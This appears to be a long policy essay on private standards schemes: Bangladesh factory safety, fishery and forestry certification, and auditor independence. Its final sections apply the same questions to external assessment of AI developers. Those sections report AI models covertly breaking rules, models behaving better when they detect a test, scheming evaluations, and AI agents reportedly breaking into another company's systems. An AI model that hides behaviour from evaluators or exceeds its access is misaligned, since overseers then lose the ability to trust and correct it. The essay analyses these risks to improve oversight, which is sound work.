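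This was a good way on paper to reduce a factory's outside option, but it gave the final sanction to associations that represent the factories. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, the associations missed the four-week deadline in every case up to June 2023, and withdrawals took more than 13 months on average in the period with complete data. The council has never imposed the fallback penalty on an owner's other factories.

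The campaigners also checked export records for the 57 excluded factories. At least 44 were still shipping goods more than 60 days after exclusion, and at least 13 were shipping to brands that had signed the agreement. In total, excluded factories exported goods worth more than $500 million.

Some of these shipments may have been legitimate. Sixty days is a short cut-off for clothing orders, and the International Accord allows for a notice period before brands leave. But some brands were still receiving goods more than a year later, which a notice period can hardly explain. The campaigners also do not compare each factory's exports before and after exclusion, so it is unclear how much business the factories lost. A factory that kept exporting may still have received fewer orders or lower prices.

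Even if the permit had been withdrawn promptly, some factories might have kept exporting. The permit exempts imported materials from duty, and the campaigners acknowledge that exporting without it is generally too expensive only for factories that import materials. A factory that buys its fabric in Bangladesh might be able to keep exporting.

### Factory owners on the board

Unions held half of the votes in the Bangladesh Accord, and factory owners held none. The council's board has 18 seats, divided equally among brands, unions and owners' associations. The Clean Clothes Campaign, the Worker Rights Consortium and the Maquila Solidarity Network argue that this change has made the council slower and more lenient. These groups have a stake, since they helped oversee the Accord as witnesses and want unions to regain at least half the votes. They blame the board rather than the council's senior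 staff, who they say are competent.

The Centre for Policy Dialogue, a Bangladeshi think tank, also found in 2023 that the new balance of votes had made it harder to take decisions and to keep the programme independent and transparent. Council staff told the think tank's researchers that they could not investigate complaints independently because of indirect pressure from employers and government agencies. The council has also reported cases in which employers' representatives asked staff not to tell brands about allegations.

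The owners have given a different account. TRT World's *First female boss vows to shake up Bangladesh's fashion factories* reports that Rubana Huq, on becoming president of the BGMEA, argued that manufacturers should strengthen their own monitoring so that the government could eventually take over from the foreign-led programme. Employers' representatives on the board wanted complaints to go to the factory first, so that it could investigate before its buyers overreacted. In The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*, industry leaders blame slow repairs on the council's staff shortages, slow follow-up inspections and the addition of boilers and new findings to the repair list. The large number of unverified repairs gives this last argument some support.

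Both sides say they want the government to take over inspections eventually, but they disagree about who can be trusted until then. The owners object to foreign brands and unions policing their factories, while the campaigners suspect the owners want to regulate themselves permanently.

The boiler programme shows that both accounts are incomplete. By December 2024, four years after the council launched it, inspections were incomplete at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. The following month, a boiler exploded at HDF Apparels, a factory in the programme, and injured at least 30 people. The council had never reported inspecting that boiler. But the delay had begun before the owners joined the board, when factories refused to cooperate and brands did not want to antagonise the BGMEA. After pressure from union representatives and campaigners, the council decided to hire 27 more engineers. By June 2026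 it had inspected boilers at 1,302 of the 1,387 factories that had them. The owners' seats did not prevent this progress, so a lack of engineers was probably a large part of the problem.

### What the threat of exclusion can explain

Factories in the programme have made a great many repairs, and the Clean Clothes Campaign calls the threat of exclusion "extraordinarily effective", but the threat was only one of several reasons to make them. The programme also gave factories free inspections, technical guidance and safety training, and some received money. One factory says in the International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh* that it got 75% of the cost of its fire system as a grant and the rest as an interest-free loan from its buyer. The Rana Plaza collapse must also have shaken many owners. Nobody randomly assigned which factories faced exclusion, so the results cannot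 show how many repairs the threat caused.

Comparing the programme with its rival, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, does not settle the question either, because factories in both faced exclusion and the two groups had different customers. North American companies including Walmart and Gap founded the Alliance in 2013 and ran it until the end of 2018. Unions were not parties to it, but like the programme it inspected factories and suspended those that made too little progress. Its members then had to stop buying from the suspended factories.

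The best causal evidence comes from an experiment with 84 factories that supplied Alliance members. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Laura Boudreau (2024) randomly assigned the factories to a group in which the Alliance actively enforced this requirement or to a comparison group. Enforcement increased compliance with the law and had small positive effects on measures of safety. Better-managed factories accounted for most of the improvement.

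Factories in both groups supplied companies that could suspend them, so Boudreau's results show the effect of enforcing a particular rule rather than of threatening exclusion. They suggest that a general threat achieves less if nobody checks whether factories follow the rule. They also suggest that some factories need better management as well as pressure. A threat of exclusion cannot supply better management, but training during the grace period might.

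## Time-limited routes into a scheme and back into it

Factories in the Bangladesh programme already have customers to lose. A scheme must also deal with firms outside it, either because they have never met its standard or because it excluded them for breaking its rules. In both cases, the scheme must decide how much a firm may gain before it meets the standard.

### Fishery improvement projects

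Fishery improvement projects bring together fishers, seafood companies, governments and campaign groups. According to WWF's *Overview of Fishery Improvement Projects*, participants must publicly commit money or other help, write a work plan with a budget and deadlines, and report progress publicly every six months. For example, a crab fishery without a catch limit might plan to survey the stock in the first year, agree on a limit in the second and enforce it in the third.

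Fishers like these projects because buyers don't wait for the result. A supermarket that has promised to sell sustainable seafood can buy from a fishery that is still improving, so the fishery earns money while it reforms. The number of projects grew from two in 2006 to more than 150 in 2020, according to Lejbowicz (2026), in *How do we incentivise improving fisheries to keep progressing?*

In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Gabriel Sampson and colleagues reviewed 130 projects, half of them in developing countries, and reported that many stalled once they had buyers. According to a summary by TABLE, a website on food research, two thirds of the projects in developing countries made no further changes after gaining market access.

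Suppose a fishery's sales during the project are worth 80 a year and certification would raise them to 100, but the remaining reforms would cost 30 a year. Finishing would leave the fishery with 70, so it does better to stop at 80, provided its buyers stay. If the buyers would leave a stalled project, stopping would leave the fishery with nothing, so it finishes.

However, we cannot conclude from a count of stalled projects that early market access caused them to stall. Some may have run out of money, or reached a stage that required reforms only a government could make.

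Mongabay's *Fisheries in developing countries stall on the path to sustainability* (2015) reports two solutions proposed by Sampson and colleagues: buyers could wait until a fishery has management systems in place, or they could stop buying from fisheries that take too long to improve. Sanchirico, a co-author, argued in *Sustainability progress should precede seafood market access, researchers urge* (2015) that retailers should insist on progress as a condition of purchase. The Sustainable Fisheries Partnership, which rates improvement projects, replied that the article had overlooked several initiatives meant to fix the weaknesses. But it agreed that some projects had stalled and that projects should have to show steady progress to secure market access.

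### Current rules on progress

Projects now report on a public website, FisheryProgress. Under the site's *FIP Review Guidelines 2.0* (2022), a reviewer evaluates reports every six months and every year. The Sustainable Fisheries Partnership then gives each active project a progress rating, which FisheryProgress presents as a way for buyers to decide whether to source from that project.

The ratings rely on evidence that the projects themselves submit. FisheryProgress' *Three Year Evaluation Guidelines* (2022) require an independent evaluator to verify the reported progress, but only once every three years. A project could therefore mislead its buyers for years before anyone independent looked at the fishery.

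It is also unclear how much a project loses if it stops improving. The notes to *fips stats*, a database of projects, define a project as inactive if it missed its reporting or its organisers chose to end it. On that definition, a project that improves very slowly but reports on time stays active. Even an inactive project loses sales only if its buyers care about its status. FisheryProgress' *FIP Review Guidelines 3.0* (2025), a June 2025 draft of the next rules, covers the reactivation of inactive projects.

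The latest global review of these projects, from 2025, suggests that the basic problem remains. According to Lejbowicz's summary, projects often improve more slowly than expected, and gaps in the data make their effects hard to measure. The number of active and completed projects may also be falling for the first time, which could be good if weak projects are dropping out or bad if buyers have lost interest. Lejbowicz works for the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which has an interest in pointing out the weaknesses of other projects because it offers its own entry pathway.

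### From improvement to certification

The MSC Improvement Program is stricter about time. The MSC says that before a fishery joins, a certification body checks that the fishery's action plan is likely to bring it up to the MSC's standard within the five-year limit. The fishery doesn't have the label while it is in the program, so it has more to gain from finishing than a fishery whose buyers already treat it as sustainable.

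Certified fisheries can have unfinished work too. The MSC scores a fishery out of 100 on each of a list of indicators. A fishery can pass with scores as low as 60 on some indicators if its averages are at least 80, but each score below 80 brings a condition that the fishery must normally meet before its five-year certificate expires. Unlike a fishery in the Improvement Program, a certified fishery gets the full benefit of the label from the start. It is kept under pressure to finish by annual audits and the risk of suspension.

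Certifiers used this sanction at the end of 2020 against the fisheries for Atlanto-Scandian herring, a stock in the North-East Atlantic. The countries that fish the stock had not agreed on how to divide the catch, and their quotas added up to more than the limit scientists advised. The fishing companies could lobby their governments for an agreement, but they could not sign one themselves. A deadline works much better when the firm that would lose its certificate can fix the fault.

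### Excluding a whole corporate group

Forestry has a more developed route for readmitting companies. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) can end its association with a company, which terminates all of the company's contracts with the FSC and bars it from signing new ones. FSC's *Policy for Association* (2022) lists six grounds for this:

- illegal logging or trade in forest products
- violations of human rights or customary rights
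- violations of workers' rights
- destruction of areas with high conservation value
- conversion of natural forest, for example to plantations
- use of genetically modified trees for anything other than research

The policy covers the company's whole corporate group, including operations that have no certificate. Otherwise a company could certify one well-run plantation and clear natural forest through a sister company. The test is control, which can exist without majority ownership. For example, a buyer may be held responsible for an independent supplier if the buyer is its only customer and can veto its management plan. The Bangladesh programme dropped a similar rule in 2019.

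Anyone with substantial information about a violation can complain. According to FSC's *Policy for Association* page, a panel then decides whether the company may stay, with or without conditions, or recommends exclusion, on which FSC's board makes the final decision. Conditions come with deadlines, and missing a deadline is grounds for exclusion.

### The way back

The FSC's Remedy Framework, in force since July 2023, sets out what an excluded company must do to return. As a hypothetical example, a pulp company cleared 20,000 hectares of natural forest in 2005 and took farmland from three villages. The framework (FSC (2023)) would take it through roughly these steps:

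1. **Agreement.** The company signs an agreement with the FSC and accepts all the costs. This does not make it a member or let it use the label.
2. **Baseline.** An independent assessor identifies the people who suffered harm. The company maps the land as it was before the clearing and as it is now, and records the damage.
3. **Outline.** The company proposes remedies, such as returning the farmland and restoring part of the forest. A separate verifier, approved by the FSC, asks the villagers whether they find the proposals acceptable and can send them back for revision.
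4. **Remedy plan.** The company adds milestones, timeframes and measurable indicators, and outside experts review the plan. Indigenous peoples and local communities with legal or customary rights can withhold their consent.
5. **Threshold for readmission.** The company carries out the most urgent work, which must at least reduce continuing social harm and stop further environmental damage. The verifier checks this before the FSC considers ending the exclusion.
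6. **Completion.** The company finishes the rest of the plan, with further monitoring.

The threshold matters because forests take so long to regrow. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a benefit that begins in 30 years is worth about 4% of the same benefit beginning today. A company that had to wait until the forest recovered would have almost no reason to start restoring it. But if the company returns after completing only the urgent work, the FSC has to rely on the threat of excluding it again to get the rest done.

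The framework has no overall deadline. The two-year agreement renews automatically unless someone terminates it, though the FSC can suspend or end the process. If the company stops and the verifier later finds that it no longer conforms to its plan, the company must return to the outline stage.

### APRIL's attempt to return

Asia Pacific Resources International Holdings (APRIL), an Indonesian pulp and paper producer, was one of the first companies to try this route. The FSC excluded it in August 2013. According to Earthsight's *FSC must terminate negotiations with paper giant APRIL*, the exclusion followed campaigners' evidence that APRIL had destroyed vast areas of natural forest.

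APRIL signed its remedy agreement in November 2023, and work on the baseline began that month, according to FSC's *Asia Pacific Resources International Holdings Ltd. Group (APRIL)*. In June 2024, APRIL held a forum with nearly 90 participants, more than 60% of them from local communities and campaign groups. APRIL (2024) presented the forum as a step towards more openness and cooperation.

Some campaigners objected to the remedy process itself. Earthsight, which investigates environmental crime, and its Indonesian partner Auriga Nusantara asked the FSC to stop it at least until all companies linked to APRIL's parent group, Royal Golden Eagle (RGE), had stopped deforestation, restored recently destroyed forest and resolved their conflicts with communities. This would require APRIL and its sister companies to finish much of the remedy before APRIL could enter the process. But the campaigners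 reasonably worry that a company could use the process to look responsible while its sister companies or suppliers continue to clear forest.

The Forest Peoples Programme, which supports communities affected by forestry, published a report on problems with the study of past social harm. In *Implementing the Remedy Framework*, the FSC acknowledged that the process still needed improvement.

#### The first suspension

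In July 2025 the FSC received reports that Toba Pulp Lestari, a company in APRIL's corporate group, had been involved in violence against an Indigenous community in North Sumatra. The FSC suspended the remedy process that September. APRIL (2025) complained that the FSC had acted before an independent investigation was complete and without giving the company a chance to present a plan. It also argued that "remedy delayed is remedy denied", because communities that supported the process would have to wait longer.

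APRIL had a point about the communities. The company had no FSC certificate to lose, so the suspension's main effect on it was delay, which also affected people with claims against it. But continuing as normal during an investigation into violence could have made it harder for communities to trust the process or to refuse consent freely.

To have the suspension lifted, APRIL had to commission an independent investigation, write an action plan and show that it had systems to prevent similar incidents. On 3 June 2026 the FSC found that APRIL had met these conditions.

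#### The second problem

By then the FSC had found another reason to keep the process suspended. On 28 May, APRIL had announced changes to its rules on buying wood. It planned to buy from companies that had reportedly cleared natural forest after 2020, including Industrial Forest Plantation and Mayawana Persada. It would also move its cut-off for accepting wood from cleared land from 2015 to the end of 2020. According to the FSC, the earlier cut-off had been an important factor in its decision to discuss APRIL's return at all.

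A letter published by Earthsight (2026) objected that the new date would admit companies that had cleared forest after APRIL adopted its own policy against deforestation. APRIL replied that both suppliers had adopted no-deforestation policies, that it monitors all its suppliers' land every month, and that it remained keen to carry out the remedy process. The FSC is now examining whether APRIL can enforce its commitments and how to obtain remedy for the harm its new suppliers caused.

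People living inside Industrial Forest Plantation's concession in Borneo have described some of that harm. In *Indonesia orangutan forest cleared for 'carbon-neutral' packaging firm*, The Standard's report on an investigation by AFP and The Gecko Project, a village head said floodwater had begun to reach people's homes. Others said wildlife had disappeared and people who relied on the forest had left to find work. The clearing was legal under Indonesian permits, so a private standard may be these villagers' best chance of any remedy.

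#### The loss of the permits

In November 2026 the Indonesian government revoked forestry permits covering 338,536 hectares held by APRIL's subsidiary Riau Andalan Pulp and Paper, citing repeated peatland fires, illegal plantations and damage to protected areas (Valenta, *Indonesia revokes Riau forestry permits of APRIL Group unit*). The subsidiary said it had followed the rules, had not caused any of the fires and had kept a no-burn policy since 1993. It warned that the decision could affect 41,000 workers (Valenta, *RGE's Indonesian pulp and paper unit defends operations*).

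The Riau branch of Walhi, an Indonesian environmental organisation, welcomed the revocation of RAPP's permits as consistent with its own findings, but demanded that Indigenous people, workers and farmers help design the restoration. The Jakarta Post's *Walhi Riau urges rights, environmental restoration after RAPP's permits revoked* (2026) reports that the branch had found repeated fires in the company's working area since 2015.

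The revocation could make it harder for APRIL to return to the FSC. The state now controls forest that APRIL controlled a month earlier, although the government says the company still has to restore it. Under the Remedy Framework, a company needs a long-term contract with the landholder to carry out remedies on land it does not manage, so APRIL may need the government's agreement to restore the forest.

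The FSC has recorded no change in APRIL's status since June. Three years after signing the agreement, APRIL is still outside the scheme, and the FSC's history of the case includes no approved remedy plan. The verifier has not yet confirmed even that APRIL's complaints procedure meets the requirements.

### A similar case with an earlier reprieve

Asia Pulp and Paper, another large Indonesian producer, has waited even longer. The FSC excluded it in October 2007, and it signed a remedy agreement in May 2024, according to FSC's *Asia Pulp and Paper (APP)*. The FSC suspended the process in January 2025 over the company's links with the owner of Domtar, another paper company. FSC's *Stakeholders call for scaled up and accelerated remedy* says the FSC lifted the suspension that summer after participants at a forum in Jakarta asked for faster progress. Campaigners quoted in Eco-Business' *Forest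 Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper harms remedy process* called this premature and said it broke the FSC's own policies.

The company regained a different label more easily. Singapore retailers removed its products in 2015 after severe smoke from Indonesian fires, but four years later it obtained a certificate from the Singapore Environment Council. In October 2026, after new fires at three suppliers, the council required daily fire reports and threatened to suspend the certificate if the company could not show that its fire prevention worked (CNA's *Singapore Environment Council restricts Indonesian firm APP's green certification over haze-linked suppliers*). The company can use the logo in the meantime, so, unlike in its dealings with the FSC, it has something to lose immediately.

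### What separates a pathway from permanent leniency

The four routes differ most in what they give a firm before it has finished.

| Route | Deadline | Benefits before completion | Who decides whether the firm has done enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fishery improvement project | Dates in the project's own work plan | Sales to any buyer that accepts the project | Each buyer |
| MSC Improvement Program | Five years at most | No label, but possible access to certified supply chains | An independent certification body |
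| MSC certification with conditions | A date for each condition | Full use of the label | An independent certification body |
| FSC Remedy Framework | Milestones in the plan, but no overall end date | No label until readmission | The FSC, after independent verification |

**A fixed end date** matters most when a firm already has the benefits of membership. Without one, a fishery with willing buyers can stay in an improvement project indefinitely. An excluded company like APRIL has less to gain from delay, because it can't use the FSC label until it finishes the urgent work. A deadline would still help the villagers waiting for their land, but if the FSC ended the process whenever a company missed one, the villagers might get no remedy. It may be better to send the company back a stage and still hold it to any payments it has promised.

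**Benefits that depend on milestones** can give a firm a reason to keep making progress even if nobody is willing to exclude it. The firm gains by finishing when full membership adds more to its benefits than the remaining work costs. In the fishery example, certification was worth 100 a year, early market access was worth 80, and the remaining reforms cost 30. If buyers offered only 50 until the fishery was certified, it would gain 20 a year by finishing, even if the buyers would never leave. But smaller early benefits may not cover the cost of the first reforms, in which case poor fisheries will never start.

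Public progress data lets buyers and campaigners notice when a firm has stalled. It can't replace outside scrutiny, because a firm may meet its reported milestones while causing harm elsewhere. Both of APRIL's suspensions arose from events outside the formal milestones: an alleged attack involving another company in its group, and a change in purchasing policy that APRIL itself announced.

**A decision-maker other than the firm** is necessary but may have its own reasons to be lenient. The FSC set a target of 300 million certified hectares by 2026. An opinion piece in The Jakarta Post, *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* (2025), presented the Remedy Framework as a way to help reach it. In October 2025 the certified area was a little over 160 million hectares, according to Forest Peoples Programme's *The Forest Stewardship Councils Remedy Framework*. Readmitting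 two of the largest paper companies would help close the gap. The FSC nevertheless kept APRIL suspended in June 2026 after the company had met the original conditions, which is some evidence that it will accept slower growth to protect its standard.

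## Who checks compliance, and what the checks miss

A scheme can exclude only the firms whose breaches it finds. If auditors miss nine breaches in ten, the chance of exclusion (q in the earlier model of a firm that stalls) cannot exceed 0.1, even if the scheme excludes every firm it catches. With r = 100, d = 0.9 and a grace period of two periods, stalling would then pay for any firm whose compliance costs exceed about 8 per period. False alarms also weaken the threat, because a firm that expects to fail its audit whether or not it complies gains less by complying.

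### What an auditor gets to see

When a shirt factory wants a labour certificate, its contract with the auditor sets the audit's scope, meaning which buildings, records and rules the audit covers. A subcontractor that sews the factory's overflow orders may fall outside that scope. Within it, the auditor needs access to the shop floor, the wage records and the workers. The location of interviews also matters, because a worker interviewed in the manager's office is unlikely to mention that the fire exit is usually locked.

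If the auditor announces the visit, the factory manager can unlock an exit for the day and prepare time sheets that show no violations. An unannounced visit makes this harder, but the person who keeps the wage records may be away. The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. If only the factory sees it, buyers won't know what the auditor found and can't threaten to leave over it.

The Bangladesh programme avoids some of these problems. In most certification schemes, the firm chooses and pays its own auditor, but the council's engineers do not depend on the factory for their next contract. The council also copies its escalation letters to brands and unions.

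### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private labour standard that covers health and safety.

Social Accountability International, an American nonprofit, owned the standard. RINA, an Italian certification body, issued the certificate but relied on a local firm for the inspection, as Walsh and Greenhouse reported in *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012). The factory's main customer, the German discount retailer KiK, had also relied on audits. KiK could have threatened to take its orders elsewhere, but that threat could not fix hazards that the auditors had not reported.

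RINA has denied responsibility, and in 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. Arson does not explain why so many workers could not get out. A single disaster also cannot show how often auditors pass firms that should fail, so someone has to check the auditors' work to find out.

### Auditors who depend on the firm

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studies auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors. The auditors measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee.

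The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

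The engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

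The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The regulator had the same legal powers over both groups, so this is some of the best evidence that better detection makes a threat more effective. The old system caught at most about 12% of the plants over the limit. With r = 100, d = 0.9 and two periods of grace, a 12% detection rate makes stalling unprofitable only if compliance costs less than about 10, compared with 81 if detection were certain.

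The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Checking a dust reading is also easier than checking whether a manager intimidates workers.

Labour audits seem to suffer from similar problems. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, or when an auditor had visited the factory before. Teams that were less experienced, less trained or all male also reported fewer. Auditors were not assigned to factories at random, so some of the differences may reflect the factories they visited. But the results suggest that a scheme should rotate its auditors and consider the makeup of audit teams as well as who pays them.

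### When a larger penalty leads to more hiding

So far, the detection rate has been assumed not to depend on the penalty. Plambeck and Taylor (2016) drop that assumption in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*. In their model, a supplier can spend money on preventing harm or on deceiving the auditor. A larger loss from failing the audit makes both more attractive, and under some conditions the supplier responds by putting more into deception and less into prevention.

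A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A supplier chooses e, the chance that its factory is safe, at a cost of 60e². It also chooses s, the chance that it could hide a hazard from the auditor, at a cost of 40s². It fails the audit only if the factory is unsafe and hiding fails, and it then loses L. It therefore minimises

60e² + 40s² + L(1 − e)(1 − s)

| Loss from failing the audit (L) | Chance that the factory is safe | Chance that hiding would succeed | Chance of failing the audit |
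| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13% | 22% | 68% |
| 50 | 21% | 49% | 40% |
| 70 | 15% | 74% | 22% |

Raising the penalty from 20 to 50 makes the factory safer. Raising it again to 70 makes the factory more dangerous, even though it fails audits about half as often. The supplier loses nothing from a hazard the auditor doesn't find, so the better it is at hiding hazards, the less it gains from preventing them. Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would conclude that the higher penalty had worked.

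In this example, the reversal begins when hiding succeeds half the time. The exact condition in Plambeck and Taylor's model depends on how steeply the cost of hiding rises, but they show that the reversal occurs whenever the supplier is likely to deceive the auditor. It is therefore more of a concern for violations that are easy to hide, such as a locked exit or a false payroll, than for a missing sprinkler system. Under the same condition, paying the supplier more can also reduce care, because it raises the value of the contract the supplier would lose. Klein and Leffler reached the opposite conclusion about high prices, but they assumed that buyers always discover bad quality eventually.

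Plambeck and Taylor claim that the condition is common, but they support this with anecdotes, particularly from Bangladesh, not measurements. Still, if the people running a scheme suspect widespread deception, they should probably make hiding harder before they make exclusion harsher, for example through unannounced visits and interviews away from the factory.

### What an AI assessor needs to see

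According to the think tank CEPA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others are already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI risks. Private certification bodies check that a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and responds to problems, but the certificate does not establish that the company's models are safe.

An assessor checking whether a developer follows its safety framework needs to test models before release, while the developer can still add safeguards. Even this may be too late if employees are already using the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records a case in which outside tests finished only after broad internal use had begun. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers should disclose dangerous capabilities and how they manage risks, even for models they never release.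 It also calls for stronger whistleblower protection, so that the public does not have to rely on the company's word.

Training records matter because a developer can train a model to behave well on a test without removing the underlying problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes examining whether training may hide evidence of worse behaviour. It also proposes examining internal incidents and whether a developer's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. Outsiders can usually only send prompts to a released model, which is not enough to answer these questions.

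The volume of material also makes checking harder. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site to investigate, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

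#### Why passing a test may not be enough

A factory building changes little between inspections, but a developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or remove a safeguard within weeks. Customers or employees may then be using a different model from the one that passed the test.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. Special training cut covert rule-breaking from around 13% to 0.4% in models such as o3 and o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the bad behaviour. The true improvement could therefore be smaller than the measured one. Factory inspections announced in advance have a similar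 problem, though an AI developer may give the warning unintentionally.

Those models are now old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones. The problem also limits what a good result means. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) than the models it was compared with. This is some reassurance that the new model is not much riskier than the older ones, but it does not establish that any of them is safe.

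### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Until recently, outside assessors had little freedom to publish without a developer's consent. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

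OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
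| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and correct unwanted behaviour | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope |
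| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for unintended behaviour after training | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that only OpenAI uses |

These are all reasonable subjects, but none of the assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments in general. The closest to such a check is a follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027, in which Transluce would examine how test results affect decisions to release models (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

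#### Access to records and staff

The assessors can see much more than ordinary customers can. Apollo, for example, gets unreleased models, saved versions from different points in training, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. But OpenAI must approve the models, periods and questions that Apollo examines, and it can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo says OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable.

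OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. This is like letting a factory manager choose which workers an auditor interviews. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

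OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators. He says OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. The three have a grievance, and Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the written terms support their main complaint, since few employees need permission to talk to each of their colleagues. Whatever their reason, the dismissals may also make remaining staff more cautious with assessors.

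#### Publication and payment

Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence that supports them, in which case Apollo can explain how much the removal weakens the report. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. These rules make it difficult for OpenAI to suppress a conclusion altogether, though readers may have to take the conclusion on trust.

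OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. For other findings, the delay works like a grace period in which customers and insurers do not know anything is wrong.

METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to models. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI generally compensates assessors with funding or subsidised computing, and it says that payment never depends on the results. Even an unpaid assessor depends on the developer for access, and an organisation that exists to study frontier models might hesitate to offend one of the few companies that can supply them.

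Goodfire finds problems and helps OpenAI correct them, so if it later judged whether OpenAI's training was safe, it would partly be assessing its own work. But Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values some independence.

#### What follows a bad finding

The agreements provide for reports but not penalties. A bad finding does not automatically delay a release or cause OpenAI to lose a certificate, a customer or its computing power, though OpenAI could still choose to act on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, reports that the company's safety committee has twice formally asked it to delay a model and met no resistance. The public does not know when or why the committee intervened.

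Other parties can act only on what the assessors publish. If Apollo reported that OpenAI's safeguards would miss covert behaviour, a large customer could stop using the models for sensitive work, or an insurer could raise its premiums. But no contract obliges them to act, whereas one does oblige clothing brands in Bangladesh.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has given METR wider access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun work with access like that of employees. The team's six members have company computers and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the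 company designs its models.

Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, subject to those exceptions. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may tell the public whether it thinks the removals were justified.

Other assessors have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviewed the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of assessors who would get more information and could publish without approval. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

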